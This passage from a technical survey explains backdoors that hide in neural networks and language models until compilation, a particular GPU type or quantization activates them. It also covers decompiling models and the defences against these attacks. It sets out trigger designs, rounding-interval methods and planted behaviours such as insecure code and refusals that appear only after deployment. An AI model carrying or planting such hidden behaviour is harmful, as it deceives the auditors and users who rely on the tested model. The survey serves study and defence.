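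Most of these bugs are not security problems. The OLMo bug wasted computing time, but no outsider chose when it occurred or gained from it. A bug becomes a security problem when an attacker can trigger it and benefit from it. If a spam filter had the caching bug and sometimes repeated an earlier verdict, a spammer could exploit it by sending a harmless message just before the spam. In an app that sorts holiday photographs, the same bug would only be a nuisance. Another of the 116 bugs made compiled code read the wrong positions in memory, which would be more serious on a server where nearby memory held another customer's prompt.

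Model publishers are especially able to exploit a compiler bug because they choose the model's operations. They could include an operation that the compiler is known to get wrong, so that the model passes its tests and misbehaves only after compilation. Li and colleagues studied the bugs as a reliability problem and didn't try to exploit them.

### When the compiler is malicious

An attacker can also use a compiler to change a model. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) modified TVM to add a backdoor to every model it compiled. They considered three ways the backdoor could reach a victim. A user might download a model that someone else has compiled, install a compiler without checking it, or use a well-known compiler to which an attacker has contributed code, for instance to support a new chip.

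ImpNet adds a few operations to the model's graph during compilation. They check the input for a trigger and set a number t to 1 if they find it and to 0 otherwise. The compiled program then returns

(1 − t) × (the model's answer) + t × (the attacker's answer).

Without the trigger, the output is identical to the original model's. Clifford and colleagues measured a 100% attack success rate and no loss of accuracy on normal inputs.

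The trigger is a pattern of repetition, which in text can be the spacing between occurrences of the word "and". In one demonstration, a filter for harmful content flagged a violent threat but passed a similar threat in which "and" appeared at the right intervals. In images, the trigger is a pattern in a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, where each of the three colour values either equals a chosen value or differs from it by one step, a difference too small for a person to see.

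That makes 300 yes-or-no choices for an image, so nobody could find the trigger by trying every pattern. The text trigger is easier to find this way, because seven spacings of up to nine tokens allow only 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, combinations. The combination Clifford and colleagues chose appears nowhere in Wikipedia's text, so ordinary tests would almost certainly miss it. But a defender who knew the scheme and could test 1,000 inputs a second could try every combination in about 80 minutes.

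The usual checks miss ImpNet because it inserts its backdoor during compilation, leaving the training data clean and the weights unchanged. Neural Cleanse and similar detectors look for a shortcut that the network has learned, but this network has learned none. As with other backdoors, neither ordinary test inputs nor a valid signature would reveal it.

The backdoor is in the compiled program, but it is hard to find there. In a compiled version of BERT, a small language model, ImpNet added about 600 lines of decompiled code to a 12,000-line function. The names of the added functions gave clues to their purpose, but an attacker who distributes the compiled program can remove those names.

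Clifford and colleagues suggest running the model twice on each input, once with a little random noise added. The noise would destroy the trigger, so a large difference between the two outputs would reveal the backdoor. This doubles the computation needed, and an attacker could design a trigger that still works when noise is added. For safety-critical systems, they mainly recommend rejecting precompiled models and any compiler whose code outsiders can't verify.

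They compare the attack to one that Ken Thompson, a creator of the Unix operating system, described in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". Thompson's compiler added a secret password to the login program, although that program's source code was clean. It also recognised when it was compiling a new version of itself, and inserted the code for both tricks into it. Someone could then remove every trace of the attack from the compiler's source code, compile it with the existing compiler and still get a malicious one.

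ImpNet inserts a backdoor into a neural network during compilation, much as Thompson's compiler inserted one into the login program, but it doesn't reproduce itself. A careful reader could find it in the modified TVM's source code, though few users read a compiler line by line. Automatic code checkers would probably miss it because the added code contains no ordinary programming error.

### Recovering the model from the compiled program

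Compilation also partly hides a model, because it turns the layers and weights into machine code. Companies that put models on phones and other devices may want to protect them from copying, but Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* that compilation offers little protection. Their tool, BTD, recovers a model from its compiled program without the many queries that extraction through a service requires.

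Compilers usually turn each operation, or each group of fused operations, into one function, and BTD relies on this. BTD first uses a small neural network to recognise which operation each function performs. It then runs the program once on any valid input, even a meaningless image, and records where each function reads and writes. If one function reads the memory that another has just written, the two are connected.

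BTD finds a layer's shape by working out the formula for a single output number. Suppose that formula uses four inputs, stored 0, 4, 12 and 16 bytes from the start of the picture, and each number takes four bytes. The inputs are then numbers 0, 1, 3 and 4, which are two neighbours in one row and the two directly below them, so the layer must be applying a 2 by 2 filter to a picture three numbers wide. Once BTD knows the shapes, it can copy the weights from memory and put them in the right order.

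Liu and colleagues tried BTD on 65 programs from several versions of three compilers, and it recovered 59 correctly. For VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, it got fewer than 0.1% of the weights wrong in programs compiled by TVM and none wrong in programs compiled by Glow. An attacker with the recovered model can calculate its gradients. Using these gradients produced about 150 times as many adversarial examples in 20 minutes as attacking the program as a black box.

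Part of BTD's accuracy came from a flaw in the evaluation. *NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) found that 57.9% of the training data for recognising TVM's operations also appeared in the test data. Retrained without the overlap, BTD recognised only about 55% to 80% of operations, depending on the compiler and its version. BTD's later steps still worked once someone had corrected the recognition errors.

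Their own tool, NeuroDeX, uses a general-purpose language model to read the decompiled code, so it doesn't need training for each compiler version. It recognised 99% of TVM's operations and 98% of Glow's, and after some corrections it recovered nearly identical models from all 88 programs with unrounded weights. It also worked on ARM processors, which most phones use, whereas BTD handles only the x86 processors common in PCs and servers. On eight programs with quantized weights, the recovered models gave the same top answer as the originals 72% of the time on average. Li, Meng and colleagues got only 0.6% by training a new model on the same 5,000 images.

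Neither tool decompiles GPU programs, and deliberately scrambled code would probably defeat both. The tools also matter little for large language models, whose weights usually sit in a separate file that an intruder on the server can copy. They mainly threaten smaller models on devices that customers own.

A defender could use the same methods to check a compiler's output, since operations that detect a trigger should appear in the recovered graph. But BTD and NeuroDeX are designed for programs from standard compilers, and a malicious compiler could scramble its output to prevent this check.

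## Backdoors that appear only after compilation or on certain hardware

ImpNet relied on a tampered compiler. Since 2025, researchers have shown that an attacker can get a similar result with an unmodified compiler by publishing a model whose weights exploit the way compilation changes rounding. The company with the email assistant could download such a model, test it thoroughly in eager execution and find nothing, because the backdoor works only after the company's own engineers compile the model. Related attacks exploit small numerical differences between types of GPU.

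### Turning a rounding error into a switch

Suppose a unit adds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, then adds a bias of −0.6 and applies a ReLU. In double precision, the three numbers add up to either 0.6 or very slightly more, depending on the order. If eager execution gives 0.6 and the compiled program gives the larger sum, the unit outputs zero in eager execution and about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ in the compiled program. If the next layer multiplies this output by 10¹⁷, the compiled program gets about 11, easily enough to make a different logit the largest.

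Anyone who inspected the weights would notice one of 10¹⁷. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, put large numbers inside the unit instead. Single precision, the common 32-bit format, has no number between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, so 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double. They built such a unit into a network that reads handwritten digits and used its output to control whether the network answered correctly. The network got 98.11% of the test digits right in one precision and 0.11% in the other. The output of another unit they built depended on the order of additions. With PyTorch on a GPU, a network containing that unit worked when it processed ten images at a time and failed when it processed them one by one.

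Their main target was formal verifiers, programs that prove a network's answer can't change anywhere in a small region around an input. They tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, and all ten missed the precision switch. The proofs assume the network runs in exact arithmetic, which no deployed network uses.

These switches are crude attacks. They ruin the network for every user, so one accuracy test on the deployed version would expose them, and weights in the millions probably stand out too. A more careful attacker would want the compiled model to pass its tests as well.

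### A classifier that changes when compiled

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, distinguish three senses in which a compiled model can be equivalent to the original. Semantic equivalence means that both models give the same scores for every possible input. Decision equivalence requires only the same top answer for every possible input. Observable decision equivalence requires the same top answer only for the inputs someone has tried.

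Three image classifiers were compiled with torch.compile, TVM and ONNX Runtime, a program for running exported models, on both a CPU and a GPU. On 100 test images per model, the scores of the original and compiled versions always differed, but by less than a millionth, and the top answer was always the same. This shows only that the two versions choose the same answers on the images tested. An attacker can still look for inputs that no tester would try and that the two versions answer differently.

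Their attack, DcL-BD, creates such inputs. It splits the network at its first activation function into M₁, the part before that function, and M₂, the rest of the network. C₁ is the compiled version of M₁. The attacker first uses gradients to design a trigger, an 8 × 8 pixel patch in the corner of the image, that pushes some of M₁'s outputs above any value that normal images produce.

The attacker then chooses a threshold, the guard bias V, for each channel of these outputs. Suppose that in one channel normal images give at most 2.1, while an image with the trigger gives 3.0000000 in eager execution and 3.0000005 after compilation. If V is 3.0000002, subtracting it leaves a positive number only when the image has the trigger and the model is compiled. The ReLU sets the result to zero in all other cases. Real outputs don't always separate this cleanly, so the program searches for a threshold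 that separates the cases at least 95% of the time, and lowers this requirement if it finds none.

Finally, the attacker trains M₂ to react to that small positive number. A compiled program doesn't provide gradients, so Chen and colleagues fed the outputs of the compiled first part into the uncompiled second part. The training minimises

L(M₂(M₁(x) − V), y) + L(M₂(M₁(x ⊕ t) − V), y) + L(M₂(C₁(x) − V), y) + L(M₂(C₁(x ⊕ t) − V), y*),

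where x ⊕ t is the image with the trigger, y is the right answer and y* is the attacker's. Only the last term, for a triggered image in the compiled model, rewards the attacker's answer. The guard bias turned out to be essential. Without it, the trigger worked in about 66% of cases both before and after compilation, so the backdoor was no longer hidden.

Chen and colleagues tried the full attack on six image classifiers with the three compilers, on CPU and GPU. Before compilation, the trigger produced the attacker's answer about as often as chance. After compilation, it did so in 96.6% to 100% of cases, which their abstract rounds to 100%. The compiled and uncompiled versions gave the same answer on at least 99.9% of normal images. The backdoored models were up to three percentage points less accurate than clean ones, but a customer who has only the attacker's version can't make that comparison.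 The attack also worked on two small language models used as text classifiers.

Four backdoor detectors, including Neural Cleanse and STRIP, gave the uncompiled models about the same scores as clean models. The trigger has no effect in eager execution, so this isn't really a failure of the detectors. Neural Cleanse needs gradients, so it can't easily run on a compiled program. STRIP could, because it needs only predictions, but Chen and colleagues ran all four detectors only before compilation.

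### The same switch in a language model

Language models have many more layers, and the difference between eager and compiled execution is small and irregular inside them. In *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) first tried training models to behave differently in the two modes. On two of their tasks under torch.compile, the trained models gave the attacker's answer to 57% of triggered prompts after compilation, but also to 41% before it. Their Universal Optimization Backdoor (UOB) amplifies the difference between eager and compiled execution before training on it.

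UOB works on a gate in one of the upper layers, by default the fourth from the top. A gate is a row of units whose outputs multiply other values in the layer. Its activation function leaves positive sums almost unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero. The attacker runs the same triggered prompts in both modes, records the gate's inputs, and finds the 200 units whose sums shift most between modes.

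The attacker next needs a direction in which the two sets of recordings separate cleanly. UOB uses a standard statistical formula, Fisher's linear discriminant:

v = S⁻¹(μ_o − μ_e),

where μ_o and μ_e are the average recordings in optimised and eager execution, and S describes how much recordings vary within each mode. Suppose there are only two numbers, which vary independently. Optimisation shifts the first by 0.002 on average, but its variance is 1. It shifts the second by only 0.001, with a variance of 0.01. Dividing each shift by its variance gives 0.002 and 0.1, so v depends almost entirely on the second number, whose shift is smaller but more consistent.

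The attacker overwrites the weights of all 200 units with an enlarged copy of v. On triggered prompts, the units' sums tend to be negative in eager execution and positive in optimised execution. In Llama-3.2-1B, this edit changes 2.44% of one gate's weights. The attacker then freezes everything below this point and trains the layers above with four loss terms like those of DcL-BD.

Wang and colleagues tested seven models with about 1 to 8 billion weights on four tasks: judging the sentiment of a review, judging whether a treatment is safe, judging whether a robot's action is safe, and choosing which of two tools an agent should use. The trigger was the word "TRIGGER" at the end of the prompt. Besides torch.compile, they used CUDA Graphs, which records a sequence of GPU operations and replays it to save time, and 8-bit rounding of the weights, which causes much larger numerical changes.

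| Optimisation | Attacker's answer to triggered prompts in eager execution | Attacker's answer after optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| torch.compile | 11% | 85.1% |
| CUDA Graphs | 41% | 61.7% |
| 8-bit rounding | 4% | 95.4% |

The column for eager execution is important because every task has only two possible answers, so a model that guessed would give the attacker's answer half the time. The switch clearly works with torch.compile but barely works with CUDA Graphs. In the CUDA Graphs case, a tester who tried the trigger in eager execution would often see it work. The switch is probably weak there because replaying recorded operations doesn't change the arithmetic. Any difference comes from other choices the software makes while preparing the recording.

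It's also unclear how well this extends to free text, because the success rates come from comparing the logits of two labels, such as "Yes" and "No". Wang and colleagues show a small model that refuses a harmful request in eager execution and complies after optimisation, but this is a single example.

### Backdoors for one type of GPU

Two GPUs can return different results for the same calculation even when they run the same software. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a matrix calculation should produce exactly 1. An Nvidia A100 returned 0.99999994 and an H100 returned 0.99999905, because each used code that grouped the additions differently.

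In one attack scenario, a company develops its model on one type of GPU and serves customers on another. The attacker wants the model to misclassify one chosen picture, but only on the production machines. If the company investigates the error on its development machines, the model classifies the picture correctly.

The attack begins by changing the model's weights so that the top two logits for that picture are almost equal. Ordinary gradient descent can do this on a single GPU, with a penalty for large weight changes. The picture is then very close to the decision boundary between the two classes, but both GPUs may still put it on the same side.

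To separate them, the attacker tries 256 slightly different versions of the model in each round. For half of them, the attacker reorders the units of a layer and rearranges the next layer's weights to match, which would not change the output in exact arithmetic but does change the rounding. The other half have five flipped bits in their weights. The search stops when one version gives different answers on the two GPUs. If none does, the attacker adjusts the boundary again and repeats the search, up to six times.

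Möller and colleagues tried this attack on three image classifiers and five GPU set-ups, two of which used A100 chips, one ordinary and one divided into virtual GPUs. For one classifier, the two A100 set-ups gave bit-for-bit identical results, which made the attack impossible. For the other two classifiers, the difference between these set-ups was enough for the attack to work. Apart from the identical pair, success rates averaged at least 94%, and the models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. Making a model give wrong results on only one GPU type and correct results on all the others was harder, with success rates from 64% to 99%.

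The backdoor works on very few inputs. The attack's success rate fell as Möller and colleagues added target pictures, though it stayed above 50% for up to four. With more than four, the attack was no longer effective, because moving the decision boundary close to several unrelated pictures at once damages the model.

To find which layer caused the difference, they also ran a model on one GPU up to a certain layer and the rest on the other GPU. Most of the difference arose in the first layer in one classifier but built up gradually in the others, so making a single layer compute identically on all hardware wouldn't generally stop the attack.

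*FloatDoor* (Loose, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) removes the restriction to chosen inputs, so the prompt doesn't need to contain a trigger. The attacker trains a language model to amplify the differences between platforms at the token that marks the start of the assistant's reply, until they form a stable signal of which platform the model is running on. This training leaves the first eight layers unchanged, because changing them would also change the rounding errors that the attack relies on. The attacker then trains the later layers to use the signal.

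In a harmless demonstration, the model began its replies with a different invisible character on each platform. It chose the right character 92% to 99% of the time across combinations of Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and server CPUs. In a more serious test, an 8-billion-weight model was trained to write insecure code on an A100 and secure code on an H200, which represented the auditor's machine. On difficult programming tasks, its code contained a vulnerability 49.0% of the time on the A100 and 15.7% on the H200. Without this training, the rate was 11.8%.

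### What the attacker has to know

All these attacks require the attacker to run the model in a set-up close to the victim's. This is often feasible because compilers are free to download and anyone can rent common GPUs. An attacker who publishes a popular model can also target a configuration that many users share, without knowing any particular user's.

If the attacker guesses the wrong configuration, the outcome is hard to predict. Some DcL-BD backdoors transferred poorly to other configurations, while others transferred completely. One classifier that Chen and colleagues prepared for ONNX Runtime on a CPU, for example, misbehaved under all three compilers on both types of hardware. An attacker can also deliberately limit a backdoor to a single configuration. One model gave the attacker's answer 99.79% of the time with torch.compile on a GPU, but only at chance level in the other five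 configurations.

UOB's average success fell from 85.1% under torch.compile to 55.3% when Wang and colleagues moved the models to vLLM. This is weak evidence about the switch, because with two possible answers, a switch stuck on for some models and off for others would also give an average near 50%. The individual results varied in this way, with one model keeping high success rates on three of the four tasks and another losing nearly all the planted behaviour.

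Batching may be the hardest obstacle for these backdoors on a real server. Inference servers process several requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of additions. When Möller and colleagues varied the batch size, their backdoors almost always worked in some cases, worked about half or a fifth of the time in others, and hardly ever worked in the rest. Loose and colleagues processed one request at a time. A busy server's batches change from moment to moment, so a backdoor might work for one request and fail for an identical one a second later. Compiler updates could also stop a backdoor from working, and Wang and colleagues list untested compiler versions among their study's limitations.

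An attacker might therefore prefer an ordinary backdoor with a secret trigger, which already passes accuracy tests, works on every machine, and often escapes current detectors. DcL-BD and UOB mainly help the attacker evade scans of the downloaded weights, which few companies run. FloatDoor has a clearer advantage because it can harm every user of the target platform without anyone having to insert a trigger. For the same reason, though, a security test on that platform should reveal it.

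### Natural triggers in popular models

Chen and colleagues also looked for backdoors that nobody had planted. They took the 100 most downloaded image models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and compiled them with torch.compile. For each model, they used gradients to alter 100 photographs until the top two logits were almost equal, then checked whether compilation changed the prediction. If it did, they replaced the less important pixels with random values, as long as the prediction still changed in at least 80% of trials, and called the remaining pixels a natural trigger. They found such triggers in 31 models, including one with over 220 million downloads.

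"Backdoor" is a misleading word for most of these cases. A backdoor lets the attacker choose a wrong answer and produce it for almost any input by adding the trigger. Here the search first constructs a near-tie between two answers, and compilation then switches the model from one to the other. Any classifier has inputs close to its decision boundaries, so a longer search would probably find similar cases in many of the other 69 models. When Möller and colleagues moved the boundary close to a picture without adjusting the rounding, two GPUs disagreed in 56% of runs.

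This explanation doesn't fit one example so well. Chen and colleagues could replace 25,373 pixels with random values, about half of a standard 224 × 224 image, and the answer still changed reliably. Changing that many pixels should normally move the top two logits apart by far more than a rounding error. The paper doesn't explain this result, and a replication would be useful.

Even if the 31 cases are only near-ties, they show that popular, unmodified models lack decision equivalence. The practical danger is small, though, because an attacker can already use the public weights to compute an ordinary adversarial example, which works with or without compilation and lets the attacker choose the answer.

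### Defences and the cost of identical results

All these switches depend on exact numerical values, so many kinds of interference disturb them. The table gives the attack success rate that remained after each defence. A dash means the study reports no such test.

| Defence | Chen and colleagues, three classifiers | Wang and colleagues, torch.compile | Möller and colleagues | Loose and colleagues, invisible characters |
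|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Random noise added to the input | – | 47% | Little change until the noise exceeds about 1,000 rounding steps | – |
| Different numerical precision | – | 77% | 10% to 25% | Below 1% |
| Removing the smallest 10% of weights | – | – | – | Below 1% |
| Further training on clean data | 5% to 24% | 0.6% | 0% to 6% after one step | – |

Further training is the most reliable of these defences. Wang and colleagues report in their abstract that three defences reduce UOB's success rate to at most 2%, but their results support this only for further training, and only under torch.compile. After further training, the success rate was still up to 12.8% with CUDA Graphs and up to 49.7% with 8-bit rounding. For DcL-BD, further training left a success rate of 5% to 24%, compared with chance levels of 1% to 10%. Further training also requires trusted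 data and produces a new model that the company has to test again.

Möller and colleagues' backdoors tolerate 1,000 rounding steps, which is much less than one of the 255 steps of a colour value in an ordinary image file. Recompressing or resizing an uploaded picture would change it by far more than that, and would probably disable most of these backdoors by accident. A physical object in front of a camera could hardly reproduce the target picture precisely enough.

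With UOB, raising the precision made eager and compiled execution agree almost perfectly, as intended, but mostly on the attacker's answer. The share of triggered prompts that got a harmless answer in eager execution fell from 89% to 23%. The defence had turned a hidden backdoor into an ordinary one, which helps defenders if they scan the model again afterwards but harms them if they assume the problem is solved.

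Higher precision doesn't rule out new attacks either. DcL-BD and many of Möller and colleagues' backdoors already used 32-bit arithmetic, where the numerical differences are smaller but an attacker who knows the precision can still amplify them. Loose and colleagues also warn that an attacker who expected their defences might get around them.

A company could avoid much of the problem by testing the compiled model on the GPUs it will use. This would probably expose FloatDoor's insecure code, but normal test inputs would not reveal DcL-BD or UOB, whose compiled versions behave normally until the trigger appears. The company would also need to look for backdoors in the compiled version, or run a sample of real requests with and without compilation and investigate any large differences in output.

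The more thorough solution is numerically reproducible inference, in which the software fixes the order of operations so that the same input always gives exactly the same output. If the audited and deployed versions computed identical numbers, no switch could activate in one but not the other. Fixing the order slows inference, because compilers gain much of their speed by choosing a different order for each GPU and batch size. In September 2025, Horace He and others at Thinking Machines Lab timed vLLM on 1,000 short replies from an 8-billion-weight model. It took 26 seconds with default settings and 42 seconds, about 60% longer, with operations whose results don't depend on the batch size.

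Using 32-bit numbers throughout, as Loose and colleagues did, doubles the memory that a 16-bit model needs for its weights and key-value cache. It also causes a slowdown that they call significant but don't quantify. Neither method guarantees identical results on different hardware. Operations that don't depend on the batch size give consistent results on one type of GPU, but an A100 and an H100 can still add the same numbers in different orders.

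## Backdoors that appear only after quantization

Fixing the order of operations can't protect a company that quantizes its model, because rounding gives the deployed model different weights from the one the company tested. Most people who run language models on their own machines accept this difference to save memory. A model with 8 billion weights takes 16 GB at 16 bits per weight and about 4 GB at 4 bits, and popular libraries can round the weights while loading the model. Since 2021, researchers have shown that a publisher can choose weights so that the model behaves well until someone rounds them.

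### The room that rounding leaves

If quantization rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of 0.5, every weight from 0.25 up to 0.75 becomes 0.5. An attacker can then move a weight anywhere in that interval, which changes the full-precision model but not the quantized one. A language model has billions of weights that can be moved in this way. For example, a unit with inputs 1 and −1 and weights 0.7 and 0.3 computes a sum of 0.4. Swapping the weights gives −0.4, which a ReLU turns into zero. After rounding, both versions have two weights of 0.5 and a sum of 0.

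The simplest methods in common use, LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4, round weights in blocks. The program finds the largest absolute value in a block, s, divides every weight by it and rounds each result to the nearest entry in a fixed list. If a₁, a₂ and a₃ are neighbouring entries, every weight between

s · (a₁ + a₂)/2 and s · (a₂ + a₃)/2

becomes s · a₂. A 4-bit list has at most 16 entries and an 8-bit list at most 256, so the intervals are much wider at four bits.

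Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, used these intervals to attack language models in three steps. They first fine-tuned a model to be malicious both before and after rounding. They then calculated the interval of each weight. Finally, they retrained the full-precision model to behave well, using projected gradient descent to keep each weight inside its interval. The largest weight in each block stays fixed because it sets the scale s. The finished model is guaranteed to round to exactly the same quantized model as the malicious one from the first step. An attacker can cover several rounding methods at once by keeping each weight within the overlap of its intervals for those methods.

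### Why rounding is easier to control than compilation

Quantization usually changes a model's numbers far more than compilation does. With evenly spaced quantization levels, 8-bit rounding can move a weight by up to 0.4% of the largest weight in its block, and 4-bit rounding by up to 7%. Single-precision arithmetic rounds a result by at most about 0.000006% of its value, some 66,000 times less than the 8-bit figure. The gap is much smaller for models that already compute in 16 bits.

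For an attacker, the predictability of numerical errors probably matters more than their size. Compilation backdoors have to amplify errors that vary with the input, the GPU and the batch size. Simple quantization rounds the weights to the same malicious values on any hardware and for any input, so the attacker can train and test the malicious model in advance. Even the Universal Optimization Backdoor succeeded more often with 8-bit rounding than with torch.compile.

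### From image classifiers to language models

The first attacks targeted image classifiers. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) trained a network for two goals at once, to ignore a trigger at full precision and to respond to it after rounding. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) repeated the attack on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, and measured a success rate above 90% at eight bits. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) planted backdoors that stayed inactive until a user converted the model with TFLite or PyTorch Mobile, two standard toolkits for phones. It planted the backdoor first and hid it afterwards because training for both goals together was unstable.

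Egashira and colleagues adapted this two-stage approach to language models. The table gives their highest rate among the three rounding methods for some of the models.

| Planted behaviour | Model | Original model | Attacked model, full precision | Attacked model, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes insecure code | StarCoder-3B | 29.5% | 17.4% | 97.2% |
| Writes insecure code | Phi-2 | 21.8% | 2.0% | 82.1% |
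| Refuses harmless requests | Gemma-2B | 0.2% | 0.7% | 39.1% |
| Mentions McDonald's | Gemma-2B | 0% | 0.1% | 74.7% |
| Mentions McDonald's | Phi-3-mini | 0.1% | 0.3% | 72.3% |

The code figures cover only four Python flaws that the attackers had trained on, so they don't measure how safe the model's code is in general. At full precision, both attacked models in the table wrote safer code than the originals, so a company comparing models on security would have been more likely to choose them. Phi-3-mini's safety training did not prevent the attack.

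Some models are easier to attack than others. Phi-2 has more large weights than StarCoder-1B, which makes its intervals almost twice as wide. The gap in code security between the full-precision and quantized versions was up to 80 percentage points for Phi-2 and 56 for StarCoder-1B.

The training objective also affects how well the attack works. In *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained the model to widen the gap between the probabilities of the harmful and the harmless answer. On Llama-3.2-3B, the quantized model mentioned McDonald's in 69% to 76% of answers, compared with 23% to 25% for the 2024 method. A short version of the attack on a model with a billion weights took about seven minutes on eight GPUs.

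### GGUF and other complicated rounding

GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp and Ollama, two popular programs for running models locally. Its k-quant methods search for the scale that minimizes total rounding error over a group of 16 or 32 weights, then round the scales too. Changing one weight can change the scale and therefore the rounding of the other weights in the group, so the attacker can't calculate exact intervals. The 2024 attack didn't work on these methods, and it was reasonable to hope that their complexity offered some protection.

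In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) got around this by using intervals that usually, but not always, preserve the rounding. They let each weight move only between its original and rounded values. For example, a weight of 0.58 that rounds to 0.5 may end up anywhere from 0.5 to 0.58. Such moves reduce the rounding error, so the search is unlikely to choose a different scale. They also froze the largest and smallest weights in each group and the groups that determine the shared scales. About 80% of the weights kept their rounded values, which was enough for the attack.

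Llama-3.1-8B, when prepared for a single GGUF format, wrote insecure code in at most 0.3% of tests at full precision and in 80% to 87% after quantization. The attacker doesn't need to know which format people will use. A single version aimed at nine formats wrote insecure code in 56% to 89% of tests, depending on the format, and mentioned McDonald's in 24% to 86% of answers. The difference of 88.7 percentage points in the paper's abstract is the largest of these results.

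Quantizing a model to GGUF also takes more computation than the simple methods do, so a volunteer often does it and uploads the result. The volunteer can spread the backdoor without knowing it, and users may never download or test the full-precision version.

Some quantization methods are harder to attack. GPTQ compensates for the error in one weight by adjusting others, so how each weight is rounded depends on its neighbours. When Egashira and colleagues tried their GGUF attack on GPTQ with a smaller model, the quantized model wrote insecure code in 57% of tests but mentioned McDonald's in only 1% of answers. *Widening the Gap* (2026) attacks more sophisticated quantization methods by planting outliers, which are unusually large weights. With simple block rounding, one outlier raises s and so widens the intervals of all the other weights in its block.

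### Agents, wrong guesses and adapters

Quantized agents can do more damage than quantized chatbots because other software carries out their commands. In *AGENTQ*, Liu and Yan (2026) began by applying the 2024 method directly to agents. The planted behaviour appeared after rounding, but the agent became useless, producing about five tool calls on harmless requests where one was correct. They then limited the malicious training to roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, which left the layers nearest the output unchanged and preserved most of the agent's ability to use tools.

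The tests covered six models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights. The attack never worked at full precision, but after rounding it worked on 76% to 100% of the inputs with a trigger phrase. The rate reported in each case is the highest from three rounding methods, so the other two may have done much worse.

The attacker doesn't need to know what the user will ask, because the trigger can arrive in text that a tool returns, such as a message in the email assistant's mailbox. When Liu and Yan placed the trigger in a tool's output, the attack worked in all 30 trials on a quantized Qwen3.5-9B agent and never on the full-precision agent. However, the attacker has to guess the name of a tool that the victim's agent can use. In a small test of different rounding methods, the attack worked 87% of the time with AWQ, which still rounds each weight separately, and never with GPTQ.

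In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when an attacker wrongly guesses the victim's rounding method. They trained two translation models to swap "enemy" and "ally" in synthetic military messages from English to Ukrainian, and prepared the attack for 8-bit rounding only. One model swapped 84% of the terms at eight bits, 46% with NF4 and 5% with two other 4-bit methods. The other swapped 86% at eight bits and about 5% or 6% with all three 4-bit methods. Another experiment in the paper gives an 8-bit rate of 56% for the first model, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Still, an attacker who doesn't know the victim's method would clearly do better to target several at once.

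An adapter attack requires even less control. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that specialises a model for one task. In the common LoRA design, a layer with weights W computes (W + BA)x, where x is the layer's input and B and A are the adapter's two thin matrices. A company might take W from a developer it trusts and download only the adapter from a stranger.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, attacked such a company without altering the base model. Since W is public, the attacker can quantize it with several common methods and calculate how each one changes the weights. The attacker then trains the adapter to give correct answers when attached to the original base and wrong answers about a chosen topic when attached to a quantized one. Training also includes slightly altered versions of these changes, to prepare the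 adapter for quantization settings the attacker hasn't tried. The adapter has to react to a change it can't control, much as the compilation backdoors do, and no interval protects the planted behaviour.

One of their adapters moderated content. At full precision, it labeled 7% of the targeted unsafe requests as safe, the same as the harmless adapter it was based on. When quantized with the five methods used in training, it labeled 48% to 94% as safe. Two other adapters, which judged financial news and chose functions for an agent, gave the attacker's answer in 88% to 100% of targeted cases.

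The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's quantization method, settings or software, but the attack succeeds less often when they differ from those used in training. With three such 4-bit toolkits, it succeeded 40% to 78% of the time, and with 8-bit rounding, 12% to 16%. If the victim merges the adapter into the base model before rounding, success is hard to predict, with rates ranging from 2% to 98%.

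### Testing the quantized model

The most direct defence is to repeat the tests on the quantized model. Egashira and colleagues recommended this in 2024, and noted that model-sharing platforms such as Hugging Face didn't do it. Because their attacks affect ordinary requests, a standard security test of the quantized model would probably reveal the insecure code, and reading a few dozen answers would reveal the advertisements.

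Li and colleagues turned this into an audit that runs the same labelled examples before and after quantization and counts the answers that change from right to wrong. The audit rejected their malicious adapters in 99% to 100% of trials and harmless ones in at most 4%. But it rejected an adapter only if the share of answers that went wrong in some group exceeded a limit, which was 12.5% in one task and 50% in the other two. An attacker who targeted a small part of a group could stay below that limit. Neither kind of test would reliably expose a secret trigger such as AgentQ's.

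A company that finds a malicious adapter can also repair it. Li and colleagues retrained their malicious adapters on the quantized base model with up to 256 trusted examples per task. Average attack success rates fell to 6% or less, and scores on normal inputs dropped by at most 1.5 points.

### Noise and task arithmetic

Other defences change the weights before rounding, so that some cross a rounding boundary and no longer round to the values the attacker planned. The simplest adds random noise. With noise of standard deviation 0.001, the share of Phi-2's code that was secure after 8-bit rounding rose from 18.5% to 97.5%, and the model's score on a coding test didn't fall. Reducing the noise to 0.0001 left most of the attack in place, while increasing it to 0.01 cut the coding score from 44 to 14. The right amount varies by model. For Llama-3.1-8B, 0.0001 was enough and 0.001 caused a noticeable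 loss of quality. A defender who doesn't know the planted behaviour can measure the loss of quality but can't tell whether the backdoor is gone.

Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, proposed a more targeted change called QVec. It relies on task arithmetic, the finding that the difference between two sets of weights can represent a behaviour, which people can then add or subtract. If Q(W) is the quantized version of W, the difference is δ = Q(W) − W. QVec subtracts a multiple of it,

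W′ = W − αδ,

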